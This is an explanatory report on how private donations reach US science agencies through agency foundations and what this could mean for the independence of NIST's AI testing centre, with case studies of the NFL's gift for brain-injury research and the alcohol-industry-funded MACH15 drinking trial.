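# Private donations to public evaluation bodies and the independence of AI safety testing

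## How private money reaches government science and AI testing

An agency foundation is a nonprofit that Congress has created to raise private money for one federal agency. It is not part of the government, so its staff can do things that the agency's staff often cannot, such as ask a company for a donation. Three of these foundations serve US health agencies: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which carry out and pay for medical research; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which track and fight disease; and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices and much of the food supply. A bill called the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act would create another for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's centre for testing advanced AI models.

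The health foundations have taken money from donors with a stake in the research, and some of those gifts ended in scandal. AI developers would have a similar stake in government tests of their models. A donor might influence the testing without changing any results, by paying for tests of one risk and not of another.

### Limits on gifts to federal agencies

Congress decides how much each agency may spend, and an agency that could top up its budget with donations would slip out of part of that control. The default in US law is therefore no gifts at all. GAO, in *Gifts of Goods and Services to the Government* (2002), stated the rule: without authority from a statute, an agency may not accept goods or services for its own use. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

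*A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces the CDC's authority to accept gifts to section 231 of the Public Health Service Act, which allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to accept them for the public health service. NIH relies on the same section. NIST's authority comes through its parent, the Department of Commerce. Under *15 USC 1522*, the Secretary of Commerce may accept gifts and bequests that help the department's work. The money goes into a separate fund at the Treasury, and the department must use it "as nearly as possible" on the donor's terms. NIST can therefore already accept donations with conditions attached, without a foundation.

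The Commerce Department limits this power through *Gifts and Bequests* (2009), an internal order that covers NIST. An official may accept a gift only if it helps the department's work, the donor has not asked for favourable action in return, and a reasonable person who knew all the facts would not question the department's integrity. The official must consider the donor's identity, the gift's purpose and size, and whether the department has any sensitive matter pending that affects the donor. The Secretary, a political appointee, must approve any gift above $35,000, which would include any gift large enough to matter to an AI testing programme.

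The rules on whether an agency may ask for money are less clear than those on whether it may accept it. Under *Gifts Administration* (2001), NIH's gift manual as amended in 2005, staff may not ask for a donation or even suggest one, directly or through someone else. Government lawyers had concluded that when Congress let the health department accept gifts, it did not intend to let the department seek money beyond its appropriation. Apart from exceptions for applying for grants and seeking research collaborators, employees may only explain to a willing donor how to give. A coalition of outside groups quoted the same ban from the manual's October 2011 version in its *Coalition Letter Calling for HHS Investigation of NIH Alcohol Study Funding*.

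Other parts of the government interpret their powers more broadly. In *Authority to Solicit Gifts*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found that the Office of Government Ethics, which had express authority to accept gifts, also had implied authority to solicit them. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that GAO had treated the question as unsettled. The Commerce Department's *Guidelines for Soliciting Gifts and Support for Agency Activities* (2022) let the department's agencies solicit within limits. Officials should first approach broad bodies such as trade associations, then use those bodies to reach their members, and only then approach a wide range of individual companies. They may not ask the agency's contractors, grantees or licensees, any company in an industry the agency regulates, or anyone with an interest in a controversial matter pending before it. NIST may therefore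 ask for money in principle, but it may not ask an AI company that has a NIST contract.

The strictest limit is on pay. Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to receive salary, or any addition to salary, from an outside source for doing the government's work. *Outside Pay for Government Duties*, a government explainer, gives the example of an employee sent by his supervisor to give an official speech at a law firm. A fee from the firm for that speech is the kind of payment the section covers. NIH likewise refuses any gift meant for salaries. This matters a great deal for AI because the government has the most trouble competing on salaries.

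The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to create a NIST foundation, proposes that the foundation pay technical fellows salaries closer to those in industry and place them inside NIST. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows nonprofits and universities to lend people to federal agencies temporarily. A lent fellow can do much the same work as a civil servant while a donor funds the salary.

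Gifts are one of several legal channels for private money. NIH lists five ways to supplement its funding from Congress, including royalties and cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a company and a federal laboratory work together, and the company may contribute staff, data or money. NIST's AI testers already have such agreements with companies.

### The three health foundations

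Congress has dealt with these limits by setting up nonprofits to work alongside agencies. A Congressional Research Service study, *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* (Gallo, Hogue and Sargent, 2022), classes these nonprofits as quasi-governmental. Congress writes their purposes into law, but they are generally exempt from the management laws that bind agencies, including those on public access to records and meetings. The exemption lets a foundation hire, pay and sign partnerships faster than an agency can, which is much of its appeal. The main complaint is that it also leaves outsiders with fewer ways to check that the foundation is serving the public.

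The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) originated in a 1990 law. Its first purpose was to help NIH attract and keep internationally known scientists by paying for endowed positions, with salaries, equipment and space. In 1993 Congress widened that purpose to supporting NIH's whole mission and collaborating with universities, industry and nonprofits. By 2022 the projects it managed included a consortium in which 32 companies and 15 nonprofits worked with NIH and the FDA on biomarkers, the measurable signs of disease that drug developers use.

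Two years after the NIH law, Congress authorised the CDC Foundation. A House committee had written that the CDC was struggling to meet the basic demands of its mission and could not afford experiments that might fail, long-term planning or temporary staff. A private foundation could raise charitable money for all of these. The FDA's foundation, the Reagan-Udall Foundation, was created in 2007 to modernise product development, speed up innovation and make products safer. It is in the most delicate position of the three because the companies with most reason to pay for research on how the FDA judges products are the ones the FDA regulates.

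They differ enormously in size.

| Foundation | Law | Total raised | Yearly support from its agency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNIH | 1990 | More than $1.2 billion since 1996 | $1.25 million to $5 million | Gallo and colleagues |
| CDC Foundation | 1992 | More than $2.60 billion since 1995 | $1.25 million | CDC Foundation |
| Reagan-Udall Foundation | 2007 | Nearly $21 million since 2009, including transfers from the FDA | $1.25 million to $5 million | Gallo and colleagues |

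The CDC figure runs to June 2025 and comes from the CDC Foundation's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress*. The total was $1.6 billion in the foundation's 2021 report, so it grew by about a billion dollars during the pandemic years and their aftermath. The FNIH total is older and comes from its report for 2020. In its *2017 Annual Report*, FNIH had celebrated passing its first billion dollars.

The money that agency foundations raise can include government funds. Of the $176.8 million in grants and contributions that the CDC Foundation received in the year to June 2025, $98.8 million came from federal, state and other governments. Charitable foundations gave $63.2 million, other organisations and individuals $9.7 million, and corporations $5.1 million, which is under 3%. The Institute for Progress estimates that agency foundations bring in an average of $67 for every dollar of federal support,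 but if that average counts everything they take in, some of that money is public. The small corporate share is reassuring about the independence of the CDC Foundation as a whole, but less so about any one project, since a few million dollars can pay for an entire study that a company cares about.

Only a fraction of the money enters the agency's accounts. FNIH passed $22.7 million to NIH in 2019 and $13.3 million in 2020, according to Gallo and colleagues. CDC (2026) lists $5.12 million in gifts from its foundation for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 3% of what the foundation received over nearly the same period. The foundation spends most of the rest itself, on grants, staff it places in health departments, and projects it runs with CDC.

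### The path of a gift

A gift begins when a donor approaches the foundation with an interest, or the foundation approaches a donor with a project that agency scientists would like to do. They agree on a sum and a purpose, and the money is then reserved for that purpose. Most of the contributions to the CDC Foundation in 2025 were restricted to some field, and most of its net assets were money that donors had tied to particular projects.

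From there the money can take one of two routes. In the first, the foundation keeps the money and runs the project. For example, the Pew Charitable Trusts, a private charity, supports work on the overuse of antibiotics through the CDC Foundation. The foundation runs the project with the CDC's Office of Antibiotic Stewardship, and they help state health departments use prescribing records from Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The CDC contributes its expertise and name, but Pew's money stays with the foundation and those it pays.

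On the other route, the foundation makes a gift of its own to the agency. The CDC Foundation's *Corporations, Foundations & Organizations* lists Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, among the donors of $50,000 or more. The CDC's list of gifts from the foundation includes $38,355 to the agency's global health centre for a project with Gavi's name in the title. The largest of the 26 gifts on that list, $1.54 million, paid for analysing how people respond to new oral polio vaccines and how long they shed the virus. The CDC classes all 26 as conditional gifts, but the projects were not necessarily all donors' ideas. A CDC scientist may have wanted the polio study for years before the foundation found someone to pay for it, and we can't tell from a list of titles and sums who thought of it first.

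NIH's manual has the most detail on what happens when a gift arrives at the agency. The institute receiving the money has 20 working days to decide whether to accept it. For a gift of $5,000 or more from a private organisation, an official fills in a survey about conflicts of interest. NIH's *Gift Transmittal Checklist* (2011) includes a question about whether the institute controls contracts, grants or clinical trials in which the donor has an interest. If the donor has or wants business with NIH, lawyers review the gift. NIH must refuse a gift if the donor expects something in return, such as a contract. A deputy director of NIH as a whole decides on gifts above $2 million.

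The money then goes into a government account, with a separate allowance for each set of conditions. The research team can spend it only for the stated purpose, under the same controls as money from Congress. Any money left at the end goes to the institute's general gift fund, never back to the donor.

FNIH is the only outside body that may pass other people's money on to NIH. Because Congress authorised it to do so, NIH does not count it as a "prohibited source", meaning an organisation that has or seeks business with the agency. When a company gives through FNIH, NIH's form seems to list the foundation as the donor, so the foundation would be mainly responsible for asking what the company wants.

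A donor could influence the work at three points along this path. The first is the choice of question, when the donor and foundation agree on the purpose. The second is the choice of researcher. NIH may accept a gift for a project in a particular laboratory, or even for the work of an employee whom the donor names, so long as NIH and not the employee is the main beneficiary. The third is the result, which a donor might influence through the design of the study, the analysis, or the decision to publish. The gift rules are much stricter about the result than about the question. As Congress wrote them, they allow a donor to name the question, but they bar gifts in exchange for benefits, which rules out demanding a favourable finding.

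A conflict of interest exists when someone's private stake could bias how they carry out a public duty. An official who tests AI models while holding shares in a company that makes one of them has a conflict of interest, even if every test is honest. An earmarked gift is a donation that the recipient may spend only on a purpose the donor has named, such as $1 million to a testing centre for tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons. NIH's "conditional gift" is a narrower category. NIH treats a donation for "cancer research" as unconditional, even though the donor has named its purpose.

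Steering of questions is influence on which topics people study or test. Suppose the centre with the $1 million runs a dozen tests on biology and drops its plan to test whether chatbots mislead voters. The donor has steered its questions, even though every number it publishes may be correct. Result bias is influence on the findings once the question is set. For example, testers who hope for another grant from a developer might run a test five times and report only the run in which the developer's model did well. Other people can in principle catch result bias by repeating the test, but they can't catch steering this way because the dropped test was never run.

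### NIST, CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute

NIST is the federal agency for the science of measurement. It maintains reference materials, calibrates instruments and helps industry agree on technical standards, but it does not regulate anyone. In 2024 it had about 3,400 staff and about 2,700 guest researchers from universities, companies and other agencies, according to the Institute for Progress. NIST was measuring AI long before the present boom. Its work includes MNIST, a 1995 database for testing image recognition, and comparative tests of face recognition software. In July 2026 it announced an "AI Technology Evaluation" with exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

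The government's AI testing centre is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST launched to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The government later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its work includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a recent example, a set of 600 chemistry questions that tests how much a model helps a novice with work that could be used for good or harm.

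The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced models from the leading developers and researches how to test them. Both organisations are public evaluation bodies, meaning government organisations that test AI models for capabilities and risks.

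CAISSI depends on NIST, an agency with little money to spare. The Federation of American Scientists puts NIST's entire budget at roughly $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year. That is under half a percent of federal spending on research and development, and from fiscal year 2022 NIST received less than it asked for. The Institute for Progress describes leaking ceilings that have damaged scientific equipment. Both organisations are campaigning for a NIST foundation and have reason to emphasise the shortage, but their claim that NIST has trouble hiring rests on work by GAO, which found that the agency faces stiff competition and falling numbers of applicants for highly specialised jobs. Leading AI companies pay many times a federal salary. Appropriations also come slowly, and a centre that needs people and computing time to test a new model cannot wait a year for them.

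The Federation cites an estimate that big foundations and individual donors had put about $1.5 billion into AI work by the time it wrote, more than NIST's annual budget. In November 2023, ten large philanthropies promised another $200 million to reduce AI's harms and encourage responsible use. Neither sum was available to NIST, and the Federation concedes that nobody knows how much a NIST foundation would raise.

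Besides its proposed fellowships, the Institute for Progress would have a foundation pay for rapid evaluations of new AI systems and prizes for better benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to score models. It presents these as additions to public funding, for work NIST is badly placed to do itself, and warns Congress to guard against conflicts of interest between the foundation and its donors. Both the evaluations and the prizes could give donors influence over what is tested, because someone must decide which capabilities are worth measuring before running an evaluation or judging a benchmark.

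## Case report: the National Football League and NIH brain research

In 2012 the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league in American football, pledged $30 million to NIH, through FNIH, for research on sports injuries. HuffPost reported that the league called this the largest donation it had made to any organisation in its 92-year history. Three years later the league and NIH fell out over who should do the research. Gallo and colleagues begin their discussion of conflicts of interest at agency foundations with this dispute.

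### The gift and the Boston award

The league had a large stake in what researchers might find. Pathologists had identified chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease that experts link to repeated blows to the head, in dozens of dead NFL players, but doctors had no established way to diagnose it in living people. A reliable test would help show how many current and former players had the disease, and so how dangerous the game was.

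Formally, NIH had complete control of the science. *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study* (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016) reports that the league described its gift as "unrestricted" and that its commissioner, Roger Goodell, insisted NIH would decide how best to spend it. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later said the research agreement was clear that the league "could not weigh in on the grant selection process", according to *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study*, published on the league's own website. The gift was earmarked, since the league had named a purpose, but NIH was to choose the questions and the researchers within that purpose.

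In 2013 NIH gave $12 million to two groups trying to establish the defining features of CTE. The next project, at $16 million, was to follow former NFL and college players for seven years to find ways of diagnosing the disease in living people. NIH chooses among applications by peer review, in which scientists in the field assess each proposal. It selected a team led by Robert Stern, a neuroscientist at Boston University who had publicly criticised the league's handling of concussions.

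The league learned of the choice before NIH announced it. Much of what followed is known from officials' emails that Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, obtained through a freedom of information request and described in *500+ Pages of Documents on NFL Attempts to Influence NIH Funding*. On 17 June 2015 Maria Freire, who ran FNIH, told Walter Koroshetz, the acting director of NIH's neurology institute, that several doctors connected to the league had concerns. One was Betsy Nabel, the league's chief medical officer, and Koroshetz spoke to her by phone the same day. The next day he wrote to her that, according to FNIH, the league was questioning the decision and asking the foundation to slow the process.

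The league alleged a conflict of interest between Stern and members of the review panel, and it doubted Stern's ability to be "unbiased and collaborative". Koroshetz reminded Nabel that the law did not allow him to discuss a particular grant before the public announcement, and that NIH could not let third parties influence its funding decisions. Nabel replied that she was "taking a neutral stance here".

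Koroshetz was blunter with Freire: "NIH is going to fund it with or without NFL support." But he also suggested expanding the study as a compromise, "so that the Boston site which the NFL fears doesn't dominate".

The talks went on into the autumn. On 17 November Freire described a conference call between NIH, her own staff and Jeff Miller, a senior league official. She asked Koroshetz for the completed research plan so that she could pass it to the league "for their consideration". In December, about six months after the league first objected, the neurology institute announced that it would pay the whole $16 million from its own budget, and Stern's team kept the award.

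### The competing accounts

ESPN reported that month that the league had backed out. The league and FNIH denied that the league had intervened, according to 6abc's *Congress members ask NFL why it attempted to intervene in research*. A month later, Fainaru and Fainaru-Wada (2016) contradicted these denials in *NFL health officials confronted NIH about researcher selection*, reporting that three of the league's top health and safety officers had confronted NIH the previous June. Four Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee were by then asking whether the league had a veto over NIH research, according to an article that Rep. Diana DeGette's office republished as *Congressional reps* (2016).

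Staff for the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats interviewed officials from NIH, FNIH and the league, collected emails, and published a 91-page report in May 2016. The Democrats announced their findings in *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016). Besides the accusation against the league, their central findings were that NIH had preserved the integrity of its grant review and that FNIH had not properly served as an intermediary.

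The first finding has good support. *How the NFL tried to manipulate a government study on football* (2016), a Los Angeles Times column, reports that NIH looked for evidence that Stern was biased or had a conflict of interest and found none, and that the committee staff agreed. The staff did find a conflict on the league's side, because Richard Ellenbogen, a neurosurgeon who co-chaired the league's committee on head, neck and spine injuries, was a co-investigator on a losing application for the same grant. The staff concluded that league officials had tried to persuade NIH to fund that application instead.

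The emails also support the finding against the foundation. An intermediary is useful because it can keep the agency's scientists from learning what the donor thinks of them and the donor from learning whom the agency is about to pick. FNIH could have told the league that the agreement left selection to NIH and ended the matter there. Instead, it passed the league's complaints to the official responsible for the grant, and five months later it was still asking for the research plan on the league's behalf. Freire may have seen this as ordinary diplomacy, since her organisation depends on keeping donors content and the league had made one of the larger pledges in its history.

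The foundation does not seem to have responded publicly to the staff report. The league rejected the allegations. In a statement quoted by ABC7 News, it acknowledged raising concerns about Stern but said it had done so through "the appropriate channels". It also complained that the staff had accused doctors on its committee without speaking to them. Ellenbogen made the same complaint in a letter to Pallone, calling it a "basic lack of fairness", as AP reported in *NFL Doctor Sends Strong Response To House Report*. This omission is a real weakness in the staff's work, since they had presented him as a prime example of a conflict of interest. In September 2016 the University of Washington concluded that he had not influenced the selection "in any improper way", according to Becker's Spine Review, in *University of Washington finds Dr. Richard Ellenbogen's actions ethical*. However, the university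 was his employer, and its finding about him does not clear the league.

The league's argument about channels also has some merit. A donor that believes a reviewer has a conflict of interest should be able to say so, and NIH should check. But the league went further by asking the foundation to slow the process down, and it kept negotiating for months after NIH told it that outsiders could have no say.

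Republicans on the committee put more of the blame on NIH. In a 21-page letter of 15 September 2016, they asked the health department's inspector general to examine how NIH handles conflicts between applicants and donors, and whether it had kept to its agreement with the league on communications. They wrote that NIH had often started the exchanges with the league's advisers and had carried on a "months-long collaborative dialogue", as the Washington Examiner reported in *House Republicans target NIH, not NFL, over brain research*. AAMC's *House Energy and Commerce Leaders Ask HHS IG to Investigate NFL-NIH Research* (2016) quotes their argument that, if the league had behaved badly, NIH had "encouraged ongoing discussion" instead of stopping it.

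Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru found little new information in the letter about what the league had done. The two parties mostly agreed on events but disagreed over who should have ended the conversation. Koroshetz's emails partly support the Republicans, because he told Nabel that he could not discuss the grant and then offered to redesign the study to suit the league. The Democrats can reply that he never made NIH's support depend on the league's consent. The parties can both be right, because NIH protected the award but let the league into a discussion that the donation agreement should have kept it out of.

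The HHS Office of Inspector General seems never to have published a review of the case. Its later report on peer review at NIH, *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review*, does not address the Republicans' questions about donors. That work instead followed an August 2018 warning by NIH's director about growing risks to peer review, after which Congress gave the inspector general $5 million to oversee NIH. The auditors checked how institutes had documented reviews of grants funded in fiscal year 2018 and how often they had funded applications out of rank order.

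### What became of the money

NIH let the agreement expire on 31 August 2017. WGBH reported in *NFL, NIH end partnership for concussion research with $16M unspent* (2017) that $16 million was then unspent and NIH had no research plans for it. HuffPost described the remainder as unpaid, which suggests that the league had never handed over most of it.

The NFL then announced where it would send the remaining $16.3 million. It gave $7.65 million to the Defense Department for studies of concussion in military cadets and college athletes, and the same amount to TRACK-TBI, an NIH-funded study of patients with head injuries at 18 sites. The National Institute on Aging, which is part of NIH, received $2.25 million for work on dementia and cognition. That grant combined money FNIH had been holding with $1 million in new money from the league.

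The league could therefore claim that it had kept its promise to spend $30 million on brain science. The projects it funded were serious, and the grant for dementia research came without restrictions. But the league had chosen the projects itself, after consulting experts, whereas the original arrangement had left that choice to NIH. Most of the money went to studies of concussion and other brain injuries. The study of CTE in living former players, which NIH had judged worth $16 million, received none of the money.

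In total, $9.9 million went to NIH or to research that NIH was already funding, so the agency's loss was smaller than it first appears. NIH also lost some control, because it had spent its own money on a study the donor disliked, and the donor then restricted its money to other work.

### Withdrawal as pressure

The league could not change the award, but it could decline to fund it, which left NIH to pay for its own independent decision. The gift rules forbid a donor to demand a favour in return for money, but they don't require it to keep funding an agency whose choices it dislikes, and withdrawing does not count as demanding a favour.

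The league lost very little by withdrawing. It had enjoyed the publicity for its record donation in 2012, it still held most of the money in 2015, and it could later give that money to other brain research and take credit again. It got some bad press, but only because reporters found out. If the league had paid all $30 million at the start with no right to take any back, it could still have complained about Stern, but NIH could have ignored the complaint without losing any money.

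The neurology institute's budget was finite, so the $16 million came from whatever it would otherwise have funded. Researchers who had no part in the dispute, perhaps working on epilepsy or Parkinson's disease, probably missed out on grants because the NFL objected to a scientist in Boston, and they would have had no way of knowing the reason.

What an agency loses by refusing a donor depends on what else it needs the money for. If officials can either fund the team they think best themselves or let the donor fund a slightly weaker one, they will insist on the better team only if the difference in quality matters more to them than what else they could do with the money. NIH spends tens of billions of dollars a year, and $16 million over seven years would have paid for a handful of extra grants. Even so, Koroshetz looked for a compromise, and the Los Angeles Times column described NIH as starved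 of funds and therefore vulnerable to donors with an interest in its results.

The same $16 million would be more than 1% of NIST's annual budget. An AI developer might pledge that sum to a NIST foundation for tests of whether advanced models can escape human control, and NIST's AI testing centre might then pick a team led by one of the developer's critics. If the developer pulled out, the centre probably couldn't say that it would go ahead anyway. It could cancel the tests, run a much smaller version, or find a team that the developer liked better. The public would learn less about the risk under the first two options. Under the third, the tests would go ahead, but the choice of testers would look like the centre's own even though the developer had influenced it.

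The danger grows once a programme is running. The league withdrew before Stern's project had started, so NIH had no staff to dismiss. But suppose one donor paid for most of a testing team at NIST through the fellowships that the Institute for Progress proposes. If the donor did not renew, the team would break up, and managers would know this whenever they planned a test the donor might dislike. This would steer the team's questions without any threat from the donor, and before there was any award to fight over.

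An agency can protect itself by keeping a reserve, using donors' money only for work it could do without, or spreading its funding across donors who want different things. The first two are hard for an agency that sought donations because it had no money to spare. If donors paid in full before selection began, they could not threaten to withhold the money, though a donor willing to give again would keep some influence.

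The NFL case shows that a donor with a stake in the research can put pressure on an agency through its foundation, even under an agreement that gives the agency control. A single case is very little evidence of how often this happens. Koroshetz told the committee's investigators that he "was aware of no other instance" of a private donor trying to intervene in NIH's selection of grants. He was well placed to hear of such attempts, so his statement is some evidence that open interference was rare, though he may not have heard of every attempt.

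The case also became public for unusual reasons. NIH refused to yield, the donor was famous, and ESPN had reporters covering football and brain injury. Outsiders could later obtain emails under freedom of information law because the foundation had sent its messages to a government agency. Agency foundations are generally exempt from public records law, so a conversation that stayed between the league and FNIH might never have become public.

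If Koroshetz had quietly chosen another team in June 2015, Stern would have received an ordinary rejection letter. The league would have paid, FNIH would have reported a successful partnership, and the congressional staff would have had nothing to investigate. Counting known scandals therefore misses the cases where pressure worked best. NIH's trial of moderate drinking, which alcohol companies helped to fund, came closer to this kind of quiet accommodation of a funder.

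## Case report: the alcohol industry and the NIH drinking trial

In February 2018 NIH began enrolling people in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH15) to find out whether one drink a day is better for the heart than none. NIH planned to enrol 7,800 people aged 50 or over, ask some to drink and the rest to abstain, and follow them for an average of six years. The trial was expected to cost about $100 million, and drinks companies had agreed to pay for most of it through FNIH, the foundation that had handled the NFL's gift. NIH ended the trial in June 2018.

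FNIH had raised $67.7 million in private donations for the trial, according to Healio's *NIH ends funding for study of moderate alcohol consumption, CV health* (2018). The donors included Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, which ran the project for NIH, expected to add $20 million over ten years. The trial had spent $11.8 million of the donations and $4 million of the institute's money by the time it ended. NIH counted 105 participants when it suspended enrolment in May. *The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Spiegelman, Lovato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the investigators had assigned 32 people to drink or abstain and successfully screened another 70, so NIH's figure probably includes both groups.

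There was a good scientific reason for such a trial. Oppenheimer and Bayer (2019), in *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, trace the dispute to 1974, when a study found that people who had heart attacks were more likely to be abstainers. Many later studies found the same. Critics replied that some abstainers had given up drinking because they were already ill, which would make moderate drinkers look healthy by comparison. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to drink or abstain, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

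### How agency staff sought the money

Unlike the NFL case, in which a donor put pressure on an agency, this one began with the agency's own staff seeking donors. Officials at the alcohol institute wanted a trial but thought they could not afford one, so in June 2013 they wrote what they called a business proposal for industry funding. The proposal had a firewall that was sound on paper, giving the institute sole control of the design, the choice of lead investigator, the analysis and the publications. But Oppenheimer and Bayer also found a proposal to credit all the funding to NIH grants without saying where the money came from. Rabin reported in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking* that the officials also understood what the companies would get, writing that once the data were public, the industry could use them to "make or bolster whatever arguments and claims they choose".

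The officials knew that NIH's rules barred them from asking for donations. *Outrage of the Month* (Carome, 2018) quotes one official who feared that presenting anything to industry could count as soliciting a gift, "which we absolutely cannot do". The official added that the institute must not "be seen as driving this process".

Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, studied emails published by NIH and found that two university researchers made the first contact with the industry, approaching Diageo in 2013. Diageo brought in two trade associations, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies then gathered questions from other producers. The writer Dynomight, in *My Primal Scream of Rage*, reconstructed the same events and concluded that institute staff had initiated them, using the researchers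 to get around the ban on soliciting gifts. If so, the staff still broke the rules, which also forbid asking through someone else. According to Carome, an internal NIH review concluded that a small number of employees had violated the policy on soliciting gifts.

One of the researchers, Kenneth Mukamal, was a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who had published for years on the apparent benefits of moderate drinking. He later became the trial's lead investigator. In 2014 the scientists told executives that the trial was a "unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe" and lowers the risk of common diseases. Begley and Joseph (2018) report in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report* that the scientists also said doctors would need evidence from a randomised trial before recommending alcohol as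 part of a healthy diet.

On a conference call with the companies in December 2014, a representative of Suntory, a Japanese drinks company, asked whether the investigators would publish less desirable results. Mukamal said yes, but added that they were "not enrolling people of high risk for breast cancer". Someone else asked whether another health agency might take up the idea of an alcohol trial and "go a different way with it". Mukamal replied that other groups had approached the researchers with very different motives, such as studying alcohol and breast cancer. The exchange is unusually direct evidence of donors comparing research questions before deciding which to fund.

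In February 2015 Mukamal and institute staff edited an email telling an industry group that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". The institute had not yet advertised the grant, and no one had enrolled in the trial.

### A competition with one applicant

NIH is supposed to award grants to the best proposal, but the institute's staff had already chosen Mukamal and arranged the competition to suit him. In 2013 they offered a planning grant for the work leading up to the full trial, and Mukamal was the only applicant. They had proposed an extra-short deadline, which one official noted would "discourage other applicants", and a requirement that applicants get approval before applying. NIH's central office blocked both ideas, but the advertisement still asked for a specific trial, which according to Dynomight was exactly the one Mukamal wanted to run.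 An official also planned a private "vacation" in Boston, where he might discuss a grant application, framed as hypothetical, with friends who were writing one.

Scientists reviewed Mukamal's application in January 2014. One was worried about the alcohol industry's role, and staff excluded that reviewer from voting, on procedural grounds. When the institute advertised the main grant in October 2015, it first asked the central office to limit the competition to people who had held the planning grant, meaning Mukamal, but the office refused that as well. In the final version, the institute still wrote that investigators who had completed the planning grant "are expected to apply", and Mukamal won the award in 2016.

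NIH later acknowledged that two or three researchers who went on to lead the trial had contributed to the advertisement as staff wrote it, and that the institute had skipped an open session of its advisory council. Peer review could not correct for this, because reviewers cannot compare an application with ones that nobody submitted.

### What the staff concealed

After the New York Times reported in March 2018 that officials had courted the industry, the director of NIH asked a working group of his advisory committee to examine the trial. The group's June 2018 report found that several of the institute's staff had "kept key facts hidden" from colleagues and from FNIH. One email from June 2013, which Rabin quotes, warned that a senior official who would attend a meeting about the study "knows NOTHING about the possible funding source", and suggested not telling that official for the time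 being. Staff also withheld information from the director's office.

FNIH could hardly ask the companies about their discussions with NIH if it did not know that the discussions had taken place. The form NIH staff used to request the foundation's help had a question about whether they had identified potential donors, but none about how often they had met them or what they had said. The inquiry cleared the foundation of explicit wrongdoing, though the Institute for Progress notes NIH's suggestion that better screening might have exposed the conflict of interest. FNIH had passed a donor's complaints to NIH in the NFL case, but here NIH and the donors defeated the purpose of an intermediary by talking directly for years.

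The public knew even less. The trial's entry in the government's registry named only the alcohol institute as sponsor, although FNIH's website mentioned the companies. In 2017 Mukamal told the New York Times that the team had "literally no contact" with anyone in the alcohol industry while planning the trial.

### What the trial could detect

The investigators mainly wanted to know whether a daily drink changed the time until a person's first major event. Major events were a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke caused by a blocked vessel, a hospital stay for angina, a procedure to reopen an artery to the heart or brain, or death from any cause. Diabetes was a secondary outcome. The team would monitor heart failure, cancer, injuries and alcohol use disorders as adverse effects, but a non-fatal cancer would not count in the main result.

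The participants were people with a lot to gain if alcohol protects the heart. According to Dynomight, they had to be at raised risk of heart disease or at least 75 years old. The investigators excluded anyone with liver disease, dementia, suicidal thoughts, a family history of breast cancer, or a personal history of breast, colon or liver cancer.

A rough calculation shows what a trial of this size could find. If the 7,800 participants are split evenly and followed for six years, each group contributes 3,900 × 6 = 23,400 person-years. The expected number of cases in each group is that figure times the yearly rate of the event. Chance alone moves the difference between the groups by about the square root of the total number of cases, and researchers usually want a difference about twice that large before they call it real.

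The investigators designed the trial to have more than an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in the main outcome. All other rates and effects in the table are assumptions for illustration, as is the even split between women and men.

| Outcome | Assumed yearly rate among abstainers | Effect of a daily drink | Cases among abstainers | Cases among drinkers | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
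| Main outcome | 3% | 15% lower (trial's target) | 702 | 597 | 83% |
| Heart failure | 1% | 10% higher (assumed) | 234 | 257 | 18% |
| Any cancer | 1% | 5% higher (assumed) | 234 | 246 | 8% |
| Breast cancer, women only | 0.3% | 10% higher (assumed) | 35 | 39 | 6% |

For the main outcome, the expected difference is 105 cases and the noise is 36 (the square root of 1,299), so the effect is nearly three times the noise. For breast cancer, the expected difference is between three and four cases and the noise is about nine. The trial would miss the harm more than nine times in ten, and about a third of the time the drinkers would have fewer breast cancers than the abstainers by chance. The trial would have needed more than 360,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase over six years.

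A trial's length matters as well as its size, because cancers grow slowly. If a daily drink took five years to start raising the cancer rate, extra cases would appear only in the sixth year, and the 12 extra cancers in the table would fall to two. A benefit to the heart might appear much sooner.

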